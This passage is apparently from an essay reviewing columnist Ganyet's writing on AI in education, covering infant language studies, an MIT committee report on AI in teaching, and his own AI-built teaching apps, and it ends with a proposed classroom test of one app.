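Ganyet's other example is a better experiment. The psychologist Patricia Kuhl had some nine-month-old American babies hear Mandarin from a live speaker, while others got the same material on DVD or as sound alone. Only the babies with the live speaker learned to tell the Mandarin sounds apart. This is good evidence against leaving a baby in front of a screen, but weaker evidence about AI, because a talking program, unlike a DVD, can respond to a child. In a later experiment by other researchers, toddlers learned new words over live video chat but not from a recording, so getting a response may be part of what matters. These studies don't show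 whether the response has to come from a person.

In November Ganyet wrote about universities in *El MIT agafa la IA per les banyes* ("MIT Takes AI by the Horns"), a column on a report that an MIT committee signed on 13 August. Ganyet (2026) calls the report the most serious document he has read on what AI does to teaching. The university's leadership set up the committee in January to review how people on campus use AI, find new ways of teaching and assessing, and propose a policy. The students, lecturers and library staff on it spent five months in meetings and consultations.

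Ganyet thinks MIT is worth listening to because of its history. John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, created the programming language LISP there in 1958, and Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, the first chatbot, there between 1964 and 1966. But in September Ganyet had asked for evidence rather than witnesses, and an institution's reputation is not evidence, though the committee's five months of listening add some credibility. Weizenbaum is also an awkward example to use in support of MIT's authority on AI, because people's readiness to confide in ELIZA alarmed him so much that he became one of the field's best-known critics.

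The committee found that students used AI often and for everything, and that their feelings about it ranged from curiosity and gratitude to resignation and anxiety. Some lecturers were enthusiastic, while others would not use it even to correct spelling. Ganyet says the harmful effects are considerable. According to Infobae's *El MIT propone rediseñar la enseñanza* (2026), the plan aims to stop automation from replacing intellectual effort, students' relationships with their teachers and the experience of learning in person.

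The committee also says that AI lets lecturers create new kinds of lessons, and Ganyet confirms this from his own classes. He uses AI to prepare slides and examples, including interactive explanations of complicated processes. One recent application shows how a camera works, starting from the camera obscura, a dark box or room in which light from a small hole projects an image on the opposite wall. Another, for mobile phones, teaches Hebrew and is based on shabby photocopies of an old language course.

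These uses are compatible with the committee's worries. A student who works through the camera application still has to understand how the image forms, whereas one who asks a model for an essay on cameras can hand it in without understanding any of it. Ganyet could test how well the application teaches with a method from his years in interface design. He could give the application to ten students and a printed diagram to ten others, then ask them all a week later to explain why the image is upside down.
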